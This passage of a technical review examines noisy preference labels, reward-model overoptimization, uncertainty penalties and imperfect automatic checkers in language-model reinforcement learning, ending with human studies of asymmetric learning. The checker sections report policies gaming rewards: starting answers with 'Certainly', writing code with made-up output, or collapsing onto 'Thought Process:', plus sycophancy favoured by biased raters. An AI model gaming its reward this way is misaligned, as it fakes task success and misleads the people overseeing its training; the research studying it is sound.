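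The labels flipped often for close pairs and rarely for clear ones, at the rates the Bradley-Terry formula predicts, so a model fitted to enough of these noisy labels would learn the true score gaps. If the labels had followed the formula with every gap halved, the learned gaps would also be halved, but all rankings, including indirect ones, would stay the same. Random flips at the same average rate of 0.336 would instead cap every learned gap at 0.68.

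Aouad and colleagues found that the benefit of extra comparisons followed much the same curve with and without noise. For the smallest reward model under best-of-n selection, their formula explained 99.2 per cent of the variation between dataset sizes without noise and 95.1 per cent with it. These figures measure how well the formula fits, not how much the noise reduced quality.

### What benchmark accuracy hides

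Accuracy measures how often the better response scores higher, but not by how much. In the study by Afsharrad and colleagues, an ordinary Bradley-Terry model trained on the clean labels made 433 errors on RewardBench, scoring the worse response 3.83 points higher on average in those cases. The model with learned thresholds made 282 errors, with an average gap of 0.50 points.

Afsharrad and colleagues conclude that the second model's errors are much less severe. But their training penalises large thresholds, which also tends to shrink the scores. Multiplying all of a model's scores by ten makes its errors ten times larger without changing its accuracy, and has the same effect on the policy as dividing β by ten. Dividing each model's errors by its typical score gap would therefore make the comparison fairer.

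Uneven distortion can do more harm, because it can change which policy has the higher average score. Suppose one policy always writes responses with a true score of 1.5, while another writes responses that score 4.39 or 0 with equal probability, for an average of 2.20. If judges compare each response with one that scores 0, and a fifth of the labels flip, the learned scores are 0.80 for the first policy's responses and 1.34 or 0 for the second's. The second policy's average is now 0.67, below the first's 0.80, although every pair of responses is still in the right order. Best-of-n selection would be unaffected, since it uses only the order.

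Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, point out that a single hard label is the same for a preference of 51 per cent as for one of 99 per cent. A model can still learn the proportions if the dataset contains each judge's vote, but it learns to be too confident if the dataset hides disagreement by recording only the majority's choice. Comparing predicted preference probabilities with the votes of new judges would reveal this error, but measuring accuracy would not.

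### Correcting the loss for flips

If the flip rate is known, a small change to the training loss can undo the shrinkage. Let Δ be the score of the recorded winner minus that of the recorded loser, and let ℓ(Δ) = −log σ(Δ) be the usual Bradley-Terry loss. One corrected loss is

[(1 − f)ℓ(Δ) − fℓ(−Δ)] / (1 − 2f)

With f = 0.2, this is 1.33ℓ(Δ) − 0.33ℓ(−Δ). Averaging over correct and flipped labels cancels the terms for the wrong order and leaves the loss that clean labels would have given. But the corrected loss falls without limit as Δ grows, so a network that can memorise its training labels can keep lowering it by exaggerating every gap, including those for flipped labels.

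Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, propose a loss that avoids this problem. Their unbiased reward model loss is

−log[(e^Δ + a) / (e^Δ + 1)], where a = f/(1 − f)

Apart from a constant, this loss is the negative logarithm of (1 − f)σ(Δ) + fσ(−Δ), the probability of the recorded label after random flips. The model's predicted probability with flips included therefore matches the noisy probability of 0.74, and its scores keep the clean gap of 2.20.

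The new loss also changes which examples influence training most. With the ordinary loss, these are the pairs that the model ranks most confidently against the label. If the model scores the rejected response 5 points above the preferred one, the gradient with respect to the score difference has magnitude 0.99 with the ordinary loss but only 0.02 with the new loss at f = 0.2. This keeps the model from fitting labels that are probably wrong, but it also means that correct labels do little to correct the model when it is confidently wrong.

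No correction can restore the information that the flips destroyed. For a pair with p = 0.9 and a known flip rate of 0.2, estimating the score gap to the same precision takes about six times as many comparisons as with clean labels. In a small dataset, the corrected scores may be right on average but too noisy to be useful.

### When the flip rate is wrong or varies

In practice, nobody knows the exact flip rate. An observed preference of 0.74 could come from judges who agree 90 per cent of the time and whose labels flip 20 per cent of the time, or from judges who agree 74 per cent of the time and whose labels never flip. Wang and colleagues therefore treat a as a setting to tune. The table shows the results of different guesses when the true values are p = 0.9 and f = 0.2.

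| Assumed flip rate | Recovered preference | Learned score gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| 0.20 | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 3.89 |
| 0.26 or more | 1 | Grows without limit |

Wang and colleagues prove that assuming too high a rate does no harm. This seems to contradict the last two rows, but their proof assumes that clean judges would always agree, so the correct gap is already infinite. For pairs on which people reasonably disagree, assuming too high a rate makes the model overconfident but preserves the order of each directly compared pair.

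The correction can also exaggerate a preference that raters share. If 60 per cent of raters sincerely favour the agreeing response and there are no random flips, the ordinary loss gives that response a reward lead of 0.41. Assuming a flip rate of 0.2 raises the estimated preference to 67 per cent and the lead to 0.69.

Flip rates probably also differ between examples, since a judge is more likely to misjudge a long proof than a short greeting. Suppose p is 0.9 for two pairs, but the flip rate is 0.1 for the easy pair and 0.4 for the hard one. Correcting both pairs with the average rate of 0.25 gives the hard pair a gap of 0.66 instead of the correct 2.20, while the gap for the easy pair grows without limit. If the flip rate for some type of example exceeds one half, the order of the two responses reverses.

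Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, used the program Cleanlab to flag suspicious labels in five public datasets. The flagged share ranged from 1.4 per cent in PKU-SafeRLHF to 48 per cent in SHP, with HH-RLHF at 39 per cent. These shares are not measured error rates. Pan and colleagues score each response separately, but the labels in HH-RLHF and SHP come from comparisons, where a good response can lose to a better one, so some flags may mark correct comparisons.

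One method for handling noisy preferences matches the reward model's predicted scores to the labels of texts with similar meaning, and leaves out a chosen share of examples whose labels contradict those of similar texts. It does not assume a single flip rate for all labels. The method can remove isolated mistakes, but if most raters made the same mistake on similar texts, the correct labels would look like outliers.

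### How selection inflates the winner's score

Picking the response with the highest score favours responses with positive errors, as taking the maximum does in Q-learning, even if the reward model's errors average zero over all responses. Suppose the true quality of the responses to a prompt is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the model adds independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(1 + 0.25) ≈ 1.118.

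The highest of 16 normal values is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score averages 1.97. Errors account for a fifth of the variance in the scores (0.25/1.25) and, because the distributions are normal, a fifth of the winner's expected lead. The winner's score therefore overstates its quality by about 0.4 on average. Its actual quality averages 1.58, much better than a random response and not far below the 1.77 that a perfect judge would achieve.

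With 1,000 responses, the winning score averages 3.62 and the winner's quality averages 2.90, so the overstatement has grown to 0.72. In this model, selecting from more responses always raises the winner's average quality, but by less than it raises the average winning score.

### From inflated scores to overoptimization

In reward overoptimization, the score keeps rising while true quality falls. This requires errors that are worse than independent normal noise. Suppose one response in a thousand has a quality of −2 but contains something that earns it the highest score. The average quality of the highest-scoring response is then 1.52 when it is chosen from 16 responses and 1.84 when chosen from 100, but −0.20 when chosen from 1,000. Quality drops because a set of 1,000 usually includes a flawed response, which the smaller sets rarely do.

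Gao, Schulman and Hilton established the standard experiment in 2022, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a fixed "gold" reward model instead of human judges, trained other reward models on its preferences, optimised policies against those models, and scored the results with the gold model. According to Aouad and colleagues, the gold reward first rose in proportion to √K and then fell. K is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the base model. For best-of-n selection, the usual value of K is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for n = 16.

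Aouad and colleagues asked how the limit depends on the number of comparisons, M. They proved that when the gold rewards follow a normal distribution, the possible gain grows roughly as

√min(K, log M)

The K appears because a policy that stays close to the base model can't concentrate on the best responses. The log M appears because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and provide no information about others. At best, the policy can choose the best of those 2M responses, and the expected maximum of 2M normal values grows only as the square root of log M. Moving the policy further than about log M from the base model therefore adds risk without more gain.

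They tested this prediction with up to 8,192 responses for each of 128 new prompts. For each reward model, they recorded the highest average gold reward that any amount of selection achieved. As the number of comparisons, M, rose from 600 to 300,000, this peak closely followed the predicted √log M curve. But √log M is only 1.4 times as large at 300,000 as at 600, so collecting more labels raises the peak slowly. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on log M fitted almost as well. The judge and the learners are all language models, so the experiment doesn't test errors that human raters share.

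### Lowering scores where the model is uncertain

Uncertainty penalties are meant to keep a policy from optimizing for scores that are probably errors. In the normal model above, a response with a score of 2 and an error standard deviation of 0.5 has an expected quality of 1.6, while a response with a score of 3 and an error standard deviation of 2 has an expected quality of 0.6. The scores alone favor the second response, so the policy also needs an estimate of the uncertainty to choose the first.

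As with critics, engineers can train several reward models and use the average score, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. Hahami and colleagues show that all three are limits or approximations of one formula,

−β log E[e^(−r/β)]

where E averages over the models' scores r. This is the free energy that some asymmetric updates converge to, with a negative risk parameter of −1/β. A large β gives the average score, and a β close to zero gives the lowest one. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula equals the average minus the variance divided by 2β.

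Suppose eight of ten models give a response a score of 2 and the other two give it −1. The average is 1.4 and the variance is 1.44.

| β | Full formula | Average minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.32 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| 0.25 | −0.60 | −1.48 |

At β = 0.25, the variance penalty gives a value lower than any model's score, because the scores are far from normally distributed. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the penalty for small ensembles because the full formula is sensitive to a single low score. With five models, though, the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71 per cent. All these rules assume that the spread of the scores reflects how wrong the models are.

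Running several reward models is expensive. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, estimate the uncertainty from one. A reward model converts each response into a list of numbers, e, called an embedding, and its last layer turns this list into a score by multiplying each number by a weight and adding up the results. Their uncertainty estimate is

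b√(eᵀM⁻¹e)

In this formula, M is a matrix that summarises the embeddings in the training data, and b scales the uncertainty estimate. The estimate is small for responses that resemble the training examples and large for unfamiliar ones. If 99 training embeddings of length 1 point in the same direction, and the starting value of M in every direction is 1, the uncertainty is b/10 in that direction and b in a direction with no examples. The mathematical justification assumes an infinitely wide network.

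Their algorithm, AdvPO, looks for the last-layer weights within this uncertainty that are worst for the policy as a whole, relative to a set of reference responses. Because the same weights must apply to every response, this is less pessimistic than assuming the worst for each response separately. On a summarisation task, evaluators preferred AdvPO's output to ordinary PPO's in 75 per cent of comparisons and PPO's in 18 per cent. Against a version of PPO that also used the reference responses, AdvPO won 55 per cent of comparisons and lost 39 per cent, so the reference responses seem to explain part of the advantage.

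In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) train a model that outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each response's score. The model predicts the preference between two responses by averaging the logistic function of their score difference over both distributions. The uncertainty penalty depends on how much a response's distribution overlaps with those of other responses. A single comparison can't determine both the mean and the standard deviation, because a lead of 2.2 with no uncertainty and an average lead of 4.5 with a standard deviation of 2 for each score both predict a preference of about 90 per cent. The model has to distinguish such cases using patterns across many comparisons.

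When Sun and colleagues trained policies with PPO, true performance began to fall after about 1,500 steps with an ordinary reward model and after about 3,000 with their own. Performance also peaked higher with their model. The penalty delayed overoptimization but did not prevent it.

### Errors that all the models share

As with critics, averaging reduces only the errors that the models don't share. In the best-of-16 example, averaging five models with independent errors would reduce the overstatement in the winner's score from 0.39 to 0.09. If the models share four fifths of the error variance, the overstatement falls only to 0.34. Taking the models' lowest score doesn't remove shared errors either. Hahami and colleagues note that earlier experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues found such shared failures in ensembles of reward models.

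Models trained on the same raters' preferences are likely to share the raters' biases. If most raters favour responses that agree with the user, every model can learn that preference, and the models' scores will show little disagreement. AdvPO's uncertainty estimate also misses such biases, because the matrix M contains the embeddings of the training responses but not their labels. A type of response that raters often saw and consistently misjudged therefore gets a low uncertainty.

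Sun and colleagues reversed a growing share of the training labels and measured the average uncertainty of the resulting model. Uncertainty rose until half of the labels were wrong, then fell as the wrong labels became more consistent. With every label reversed, the model was confident in the wrong preferences.

Their PPO test could also have missed errors shared by both reward models. They split the preference data in half, trained the policy's reward model on one half and measured "true" performance with a model trained on the other. If raters favoured agreement in both halves, a more sycophantic policy would have scored higher on this measure.

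## Rewards from automatic checkers that make mistakes

An automatic checker can replace the reward model when answers can be tested by a program, but checkers also make mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a checker that rejected the answer 0.028672 because the expected answer was written as the equivalent fraction 448/15625.

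A checker's false-positive rate (FP) is the share of wrong responses it accepts, and its false-negative rate (FN) is the share of correct responses it rejects. The harm from these mistakes depends on both rates and on whether the policy can learn to trigger the mistakes.

### What a critic learns from the verdicts

Suppose the checker's errors depend only on whether a response is correct. If the policy succeeds from some state with probability p, the checker accepts its response with probability

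p(1 − FN) + (1 − p)FP = FP + (1 − FP − FN)p

A critic that gives positive and negative errors equal weight converges to this value. With FP = 0.05 and FN = 0.2, it learns 0.05 + 0.75p, so it estimates 0.125 when the true success probability is 0.1 and 0.725 when it is 0.9. The critic overestimates success in states where p is below 0.2 and underestimates it where p is higher, and more data doesn't remove this bias. The estimate does, however, exactly match the expected reward that the policy will receive from the checker.

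The factor 1 − FP − FN is called J, or Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect checker, 0 for one that accepts correct and wrong responses equally often, and negative for one that accepts wrong responses more often. As long as J is positive, the critic ranks states in the right order.

The policy learns from differences in reward, so FP cancels and only J remains. For the two actions that succeed with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, the expected gradient still points in the right direction but shrinks by a quarter, from 0.05 to 0.0375.

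### How often checkers are wrong

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of checker errors. Rule-based checkers, which compare a final answer with a reference, mostly err by rejecting correct answers. Language models that act as judges mostly err by accepting wrong ones, though there are exceptions. The table gives some of the rates they collected.

| Checker | Wrong responses accepted | Correct responses rejected |
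|---|---|---|
| Rules, mathematics | Very few | 7–14% |
| Rules, general science | – | 42–65% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model | 2.0% | 39.2% |
| Llama-3-70B as judge, shown single symbols or stock openings | 80.6% | – |
| GPT-4o as judge, shown the same | 14.6% | – |

Unit tests usually err by accepting wrong code, because they cover only some cases. On a sample of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, an automated attacker succeeded 28.5 per cent of the time in finding a wrong repair that passed the tests. Asking a language model to write better tests can produce tests that reject correct code. In the same study, 61.9 per cent of such tests were defective and rejected the reference repair.

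Published figures also have different denominators. In an audit of 226,000 responses that a rule-based checker had rejected, 38.5 per cent were correct. The false-negative rate (FN) is the share of correct responses that the checker rejects, so it can be quite different. If a checker correctly accepts 60 responses out of 100 and rejects the other 40, 15 of them wrongly, then 37.5 per cent of the rejected responses are correct, but FN is 15/75, or 0.2.

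Cai and colleagues compared two checkers on 500 answers to mathematics problems. The rule-based checker wrongly rejected 52 and wrongly accepted none, while a language-model judge wrongly rejected 81 and wrongly accepted 168. Gupta and Joshi quote the judge's results as 16.2 per cent false negatives and 33.6 per cent false positives, but these are shares of all 500 answers, whereas FN is 81 divided by the number of correct answers and FP is 168 divided by the number of wrong ones. For any split of the 500 answers into correct and wrong, FN and FP add up to at least 0.96, so the judge's J was at most about 0.04 and its verdicts contained almost no information about correctness.

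### Does noise change only the speed of training?

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, argue that the sign of J decides whether training improves the policy, while the amount of noise mostly changes how long it takes. They analyse GRPO, including its division by the group's standard deviation. In the simplest version of their model, a prompt has one kind of correct response and one kind of wrong response. If b is the probability of a wrong response, it changes at the rate

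db/dt = −η × (J/σ) × b²(1 − b)²

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the verdicts. The ratio J/σ is the average difference in advantage between correct and wrong responses. b falls towards 0 when J is positive and rises towards 1 when J is negative. Allowing several kinds of correct and wrong responses adds a positive factor, which changes how fast b moves but not its direction.

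The model assumes that the checker's errors depend only on whether a response is correct, that each update is small and uses fresh responses, and that groups are large enough for chance differences between them to average out. It also treats each prompt separately. The policy must sometimes solve the problem when training starts, because training cannot reinforce a correct response that never appears.

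Rad and colleagues estimate that J = 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps. The doubling would be exact if GRPO did not divide by the standard deviation, σ. Because it does, noise slows training more in the later stages. Once almost every response is correct, a perfect checker gives nearly identical verdicts, so σ shrinks and the updates grow. False negatives keep σ large, which keeps the updates smaller. With FP = 0.05 and FN = 0.2, the equation implies that reducing b from 0.5 to 0.01 takes about three times as long as with a perfect checker, and reducing it to 0.001 takes almost nine times as long.

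Noise also changes the final result if training penalises the policy for moving away from the base model. With a penalty of weight β, the best policy multiplies the base model's odds of a correct response by e^(1/β) when the checker is perfect, but only by e^(J/β) when it is noisy. If the base model succeeds 30 per cent of the time and β is 0.5, the best policy succeeds 76 per cent of the time with a perfect checker and 66 per cent with J = 0.75. Longer training would not close this gap. Rad and colleagues also conclude that final accuracy depends on J under such a penalty.

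They tested the theory by training a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on 10,239 Python problems and flipping the results of the unit tests at random. The base model solved about 12.8 per cent of the 594 validation problems on the first attempt, and training included no penalty for diverging from it. The table gives averages over five runs, each of 1,410 steps.

| J | FP | FN | Problems solved after training |
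|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |

The results support the claim about the sign of J. They don't show that noisy training eventually catches up, because the runs stopped while the noisy ones were still behind, as Rad and colleagues acknowledge. The collapse at J = −0.1 seems too severe for such a slightly misleading checker, possibly because the software gave a reward of 0 to responses that ran past the length limit, which would have lowered J further if some of them were correct.

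The two runs with J = 0.3 suggest that false positives do more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues link this to their result that late progress is faster when FN is 0, but the run with FN = 0 did worse, which is the opposite of what that result predicts. The start of training explains the difference better. For a prompt with a 12.8 per cent success rate, σ is 0.19 in the run with only false negatives and 0.44 in the run with only false positives, so the equation predicts that learning is 2.3 times as fast with only false negatives. In groups of eight it is only about 1.25 times as fast, because the checker often rejects all eight responses and the group then produces no gradient.

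### Correcting the verdicts

If FP and FN are known, the formula for the expected verdict can be inverted. The backward correction of Cai and colleagues replaces each verdict, 1 or 0, with

(verdict − FP) / (1 − FP − FN)

With FP = 0.05 and FN = 0.2, the corrected reward is 1.267 for an acceptance and −0.067 for a rejection. A correct response receives 0.8 × 1.267 − 0.2 × 0.067 = 1 on average, and a wrong one receives 0.05 × 1.267 − 0.95 × 0.067 = 0. The same formula converts the critic's estimates of 0.125 and 0.725 back to 0.1 and 0.9.

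The correction divides the variance of the verdicts by J². In a state with a true success probability of 0.9, the variance of a single reward is 0.09 with a perfect checker and 0.35 with corrected verdicts, so an equally precise estimate takes about four times as many responses. If FP and FN are both 0.4 and the success probability is 0.5, the estimate takes 25 times as many responses as with a perfect checker.

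The correction leaves some bias when it uses the wrong error rates. If the true FN is 0.2 but the correction uses 0.3, it turns a true value of 0.9 into 1.04, which is impossible for a probability. In tests with deliberately wrong rates, Cai and colleagues found that the backward correction worked well when the assumed noise was too low but got worse when it was too high.

The paper's forward correction needs only FN. It multiplies the gradient of a response's log-probability by FN if the checker accepts the response and by FN − 1 if the checker rejects it. With FN = 0.2, these weights are 0.2 and −0.8, so correct responses have an average weight of 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. If the checker accepts 5% of wrong responses, their average weight is 0.05 × 0.2 − 0.95 × 0.8 = −0.75. The policy moves away from wrong responses, and the expected gradient is J times the one a perfect checker would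 give.

However, uncorrected verdicts already give this expected gradient. The forward weight equals the verdict minus (1 − FN), and subtracting a constant baseline doesn't change the expected gradient. The backward correction also subtracts a constant, then divides by J, which has the same effect as a higher learning rate. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about the learning rate. So if errors depend only on correctness, neither method has a wrong gradient direction to correct. The corrections are more useful when a critic's estimates have to be read as success probabilities, or when the size of the reward matters relative to a penalty.

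Ordinary GRPO would cancel both corrections, because subtracting the group average removes the added constant and dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. Cai and colleagues therefore apply the corrections without group normalisation. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) also corrects the gradient after group normalisation. Its correction is exact when GRPO only subtracts the average, and approximate when GRPO also divides by the standard deviation.

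### Results of the corrections

In practice, FN has to be estimated. Cai and colleagues had a small language model recheck a random tenth of the rule-based checker's rejections, a step they call an appeal. Suppose the checker accepts 200 responses and rejects 800, and the language model reverses 5 of the 80 rejections it rechecks. Then about 50 of the 800 rejections are false negatives, and the estimate of FN is 50/(200 + 50), or 0.2. This assumes that the rule-based checker never accepts a wrong answer and that the language model is always right.

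They trained four models and tested them on six mathematics benchmarks. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved on a single attempt.

| Model | Rules only | Language-model judge | Rules and appeals | With forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
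| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The forward correction added 1.4 to 2.4 points to the rules-only results. Without the correction, appeals lowered the score for three of the four models, perhaps because the second model sometimes accepted wrong answers.

The gains were much larger with artificial errors that depended on the format of the answer. FP was 0.2 throughout, while FN was 0.05 for some formats and 0.45 for others. Without correction, the smaller Qwen mathematics model's score fell from 20.3 to 17.6 per cent, and with the forward correction it reached 31.9 per cent. But J was positive for every format, so under the simple theory the uncorrected run should have improved too. The corrected runs also differed from ordinary GRPO in their baselines and scaling, which may explain much of the gain. Training on uncorrected verdicts with the same baselines and scaling would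 test this.

Gupta and Joshi report gains of up to 6.7 points on mathematics for *Noise-corrected GRPO*, which estimated the error rates of real reward models from labelled examples. They also report that the forward correction did not help, even with the true error rates, when the reference answers were wrong answers that the model itself had produced.

### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

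Egashira and colleagues call an error random if, among equally correct responses, it doesn't depend on the prompt or the response, and systematic if it depends on a property of either, such as a keyword or the format. A policy can learn to produce or avoid such a property, but it can't learn to cause random errors.

Gupta and Joshi trained a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters and an OLMo model with seven billion on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, whose answers a program can check perfectly. They then added errors to the checker. Random errors mostly delayed learning, although the OLMo model also ended at a lower score when the checker rejected 50 per cent of correct answers. A checker that rejected correct answers in a common format had a similar effect, because the model learned to use other formats.

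False positives were more harmful when the model could learn to trigger them. When the checker accepted answers that were close to correct, the false positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50. Almost every response then received the same reward, so the model stopped improving. When the checker accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", the model began its answers with that word and stopped improving at 64.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 85.6 per cent when trained with a perfect checker. When the word was "python", the model learned to write code with made-up output, and its accuracy fell to 0.6 per cent.

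A low initial error rate offers little protection. Suppose 1 per cent of a policy's responses contain fake code, which is always wrong but which the checker always accepts. The other responses succeed 30 per cent of the time, and the checker judges them perfectly. FP is 0.014 and J is 0.986, but switching to fake code raises the average reward from 0.3 to 1 on every problem. Learning to write fake code for every problem is probably much easier than learning arithmetic, so the policy may adopt it before its accuracy improves. If the checker accepted fake code only half the time, ordinary responses would earn more reward once they succeeded more than half the time. Egashira and colleagues found that the damage depended on both the trigger's reward advantage and how often the model used it at the start.

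A checker with a higher total error rate can do less harm. Egashira and colleagues found that performance could collapse when the checker accepted wrong answers on only one side of the correct answer. Accepting them on both sides, which gives a strictly higher error rate, only stopped performance from improving.

The corrections do not prevent this failure. In the example, an accepted response gets a corrected reward of 1 whether it is right or contains fake code. Cai and colleagues show that such errors add a covariance term to the expected gradient. This term measures how the verdicts vary with features of the response other than correctness, and their corrections do not remove it.

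Similar failures occur with real checkers. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which a language-model judge tended to accept stock openings, and 94 per cent of the policy's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:". By contrast, incomplete tests on a set of Python problems inflated the training reward without lowering accuracy on new problems, and the share of false positives didn't grow over 800 steps.

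### Disagreements between studies

Some studies recommend avoiding false positives above all, while Rad and colleagues recommend maximising J. In their experiments, a checker with no false positives and an FN of 0.7 gave 16.0 per cent accuracy, while one with an FP of 0.2 and an FN of 0.1 gave 18.6 per cent. Maximising J was better there because the false positives were random. If the policy could learn to trigger them, the stricter checker might well be safer.

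Results also differ on how much random noise a policy can tolerate. Gupta and Joshi report that one Qwen model scored 72.0 per cent on a mathematics benchmark after training with the verdicts flipped for 40 per cent of the questions, and 75.9 per cent without flips. A Llama model collapsed with 30 per cent flipped, although J was still 0.4. In a different experiment, random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. That experiment penalised movement away from the base model and left out PPO's clipping. Restoring the clipping in a short test recovered about 6 points, so some of the loss came from the training setup.

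Random rewards are the hardest case for the theory because they have J = 0 and so should not improve the policy. Yet they raised one Qwen mathematics model's score on a popular benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for true rewards. Gupta and Joshi list three competing explanations: clipping may reinforce the model's existing habits, the benchmark may have been in its training data, or strong models may improve for other reasons. The gains did not carry over to Llama and OLMo models and mostly disappeared on newer problems, so they are weak evidence that noisy rewards teach new skills.

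### Error rates that vary

A single FP and a single FN also hide differences in the checker's error rates between prompts. Suppose a policy succeeds 60 per cent of the time on one prompt and 40 per cent on another, and the checker never accepts a wrong answer. If it rejects half of the correct answers to the first prompt and none to the second, the critic learns values of 0.3 and 0.4 and ranks the prompts in the wrong order.

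The average J can be positive even when J is negative for some prompts. If the reference answer to a problem is wrong, the checker rejects every correct response and accepts those that repeat the mistake. Training then makes correct responses to that problem less likely, even if the checker works well on other problems. Error rates may also be higher on hard prompts. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a language model that checked answers without a reference rejected 49 per cent of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6 per cent of those to the easiest quarter.

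Error rates can also change because the policy changes. In the same study, the checker rejected 68 per cent of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17 per cent of a strong model's, so FP was 0.32 for the weak model and 0.83 for the strong one. If FN were 0.1 for both, J would be 0.58 for the weak model and 0.07 for the strong one. The study compared different models rather than following one model through training, so it only suggests what might happen as a policy improves. Rad and colleagues' equation allows FP and FN to change over time, but it doesn't predict how the policy will change them. Cai and colleagues estimate FN during training, which tracks changes in false negatives but would miss a rise in false positives.

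## Unequal learning from good and bad outcomes in people and animals

Psychologists use the rule with two step sizes to describe how people and animals learn from rewards. They cannot observe the estimates or step sizes directly, so they infer both from choices. The evidence for unequal step sizes therefore depends on their assumptions about how people and animals choose.

### Inferring step sizes from choices

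In a typical experiment, a person chooses many times between two symbols that pay out with unknown probabilities. The model gives each symbol an estimate and updates only the chosen one, with a step size of a₊ after a positive prediction error and a₋ after a negative one. It then converts the estimates into a probability of choosing symbol A:

P(A) = σ(β(V_A − V_B))

β measures how closely choices follow the estimates. A computer searches for the values of a₊, a₋ and β that make the person's actual choices most probable.

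Suppose both estimates start at 0.5, β is 5, and the person picks A. If a₊ is 0.4 and a₋ is 0.1, a reward of 1 makes the chance of picking A again 73 per cent, and a reward of 0 makes it 44 per cent. If both step sizes are 0.25, those chances are 65 and 35 per cent. Someone who stays after a win but is slow to leave after a loss will therefore seem to learn more from gains than from losses.

*Behavioural and neural characterization of optimistic reinforcement learning* (Lefebvre, Lebreton and colleagues, 2017) found that the fitted step size was larger for better-than-expected outcomes than for worse-than-expected ones. In the experiment, 50 people each made 96 choices between the two symbols in one of four pairs. Each symbol paid 50 cents either 25 or 75 per cent of the time and otherwise nothing. The pattern also held for 35 other people when the worse outcome was a loss of 50 cents.

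### Step sizes and risk

Unequal step sizes should also affect how people respond to risk, because a learner with a larger a₋ undervalues uncertain rewards. *Neural Prediction Errors Reveal a Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement-Learning Process in the Human Brain* (Niv, Edlund and colleagues, 2012) tested this with 16 people. According to *Is Model Fitting Necessary for Model-Based fMRI?* (2015), one symbol always paid 20 cents, another always paid 40, two paid nothing, and the risky one paid 0 or 40 cents with equal probability. With a₋ twice a₊, the estimate for the risky symbol would settle at about 13 cents. Some trials offered only one symbol, so people kept learning about the risky symbol even if they avoided it when they had a choice.

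The people who avoided risk had larger step sizes for negative errors, and those who sought risk had larger step sizes for positive errors. *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning* (2026), a review, reports that the model with two step sizes fitted the choices better than a model with one. The two-step-size model also fitted better than a model in which the value of money is not proportional to the amount, which is the usual economic explanation of risk aversion. The study had only 16 people, so the strength of the relationship between step sizes and risk preference is uncertain.

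### Learning how rich an environment is

In *Biased belief updating and suboptimal choice in foraging decisions* (Garrett and Daw, 2020), people learned the average reward rate of an environment instead of the value of a symbol. They saw one option at a time, and accepting it earned points but made them wait. The best strategy is to accept an option only if it earns more points per second than the environment's average, so people should be choosier in a rich environment. Each person spent 10 or 15 minutes in a rich environment and the same time in a poor one.

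People who started in the poor environment accepted options about 18 percentage points more often there than in the rich one. For those who started in the rich environment, the difference was only about 5 points. This second group seems to have kept expecting good options after conditions worsened. A model with two step sizes reproduced this effect of order, which a model with one step size does not predict. The table gives the fitted step sizes, which apply to each second of the task.

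| Experiment | People | a₊ | a₋ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0.0050 | 0.0016 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 38 | 0.0047 | 0.0018 | 2.6 |
| 3, with an extra very poor period | 38 | 0.0279 | 0.0152 | 1.8 |

In the third experiment, Garrett and Daw added a period between the two environments when only the worst option was available, to give people time to lower their expectations. As they had predicted, the order effect was then no longer significant, though they warn against drawing strong conclusions from a null result.

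The size of the asymmetry is less certain than its direction. If a reward arrives every ten seconds on average, the fitted ratio of 3.1 would eventually make the estimated reward rate 2.6 times too high, and people would reject far too often. The fitted model offsets this with a constant tendency to accept, whereas the model with one step size has a constant tendency to reject. The order effect is therefore better evidence of asymmetry than the fitted ratio. Garrett and Daw also note that positive errors in this task come from receiving points and negative errors from waiting, so people may treat them differently for reasons other than whether the news is good or bad.

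### A wrong starting expectation can look like asymmetry

Other studies have found larger step sizes for negative errors. One is *Adaptive Prediction Error Coding in the Human Midbrain and Striatum* (2016), in which people stated predictions instead of choosing. Ni, Sun and Li (2023) argue in *The shadowing effect of initial expectation on learning asymmetry* that part of the disagreement between studies comes from an assumption about what people expect before the first trial. Researchers often fix this initial expectation at 0 or at the middle of the possible rewards.

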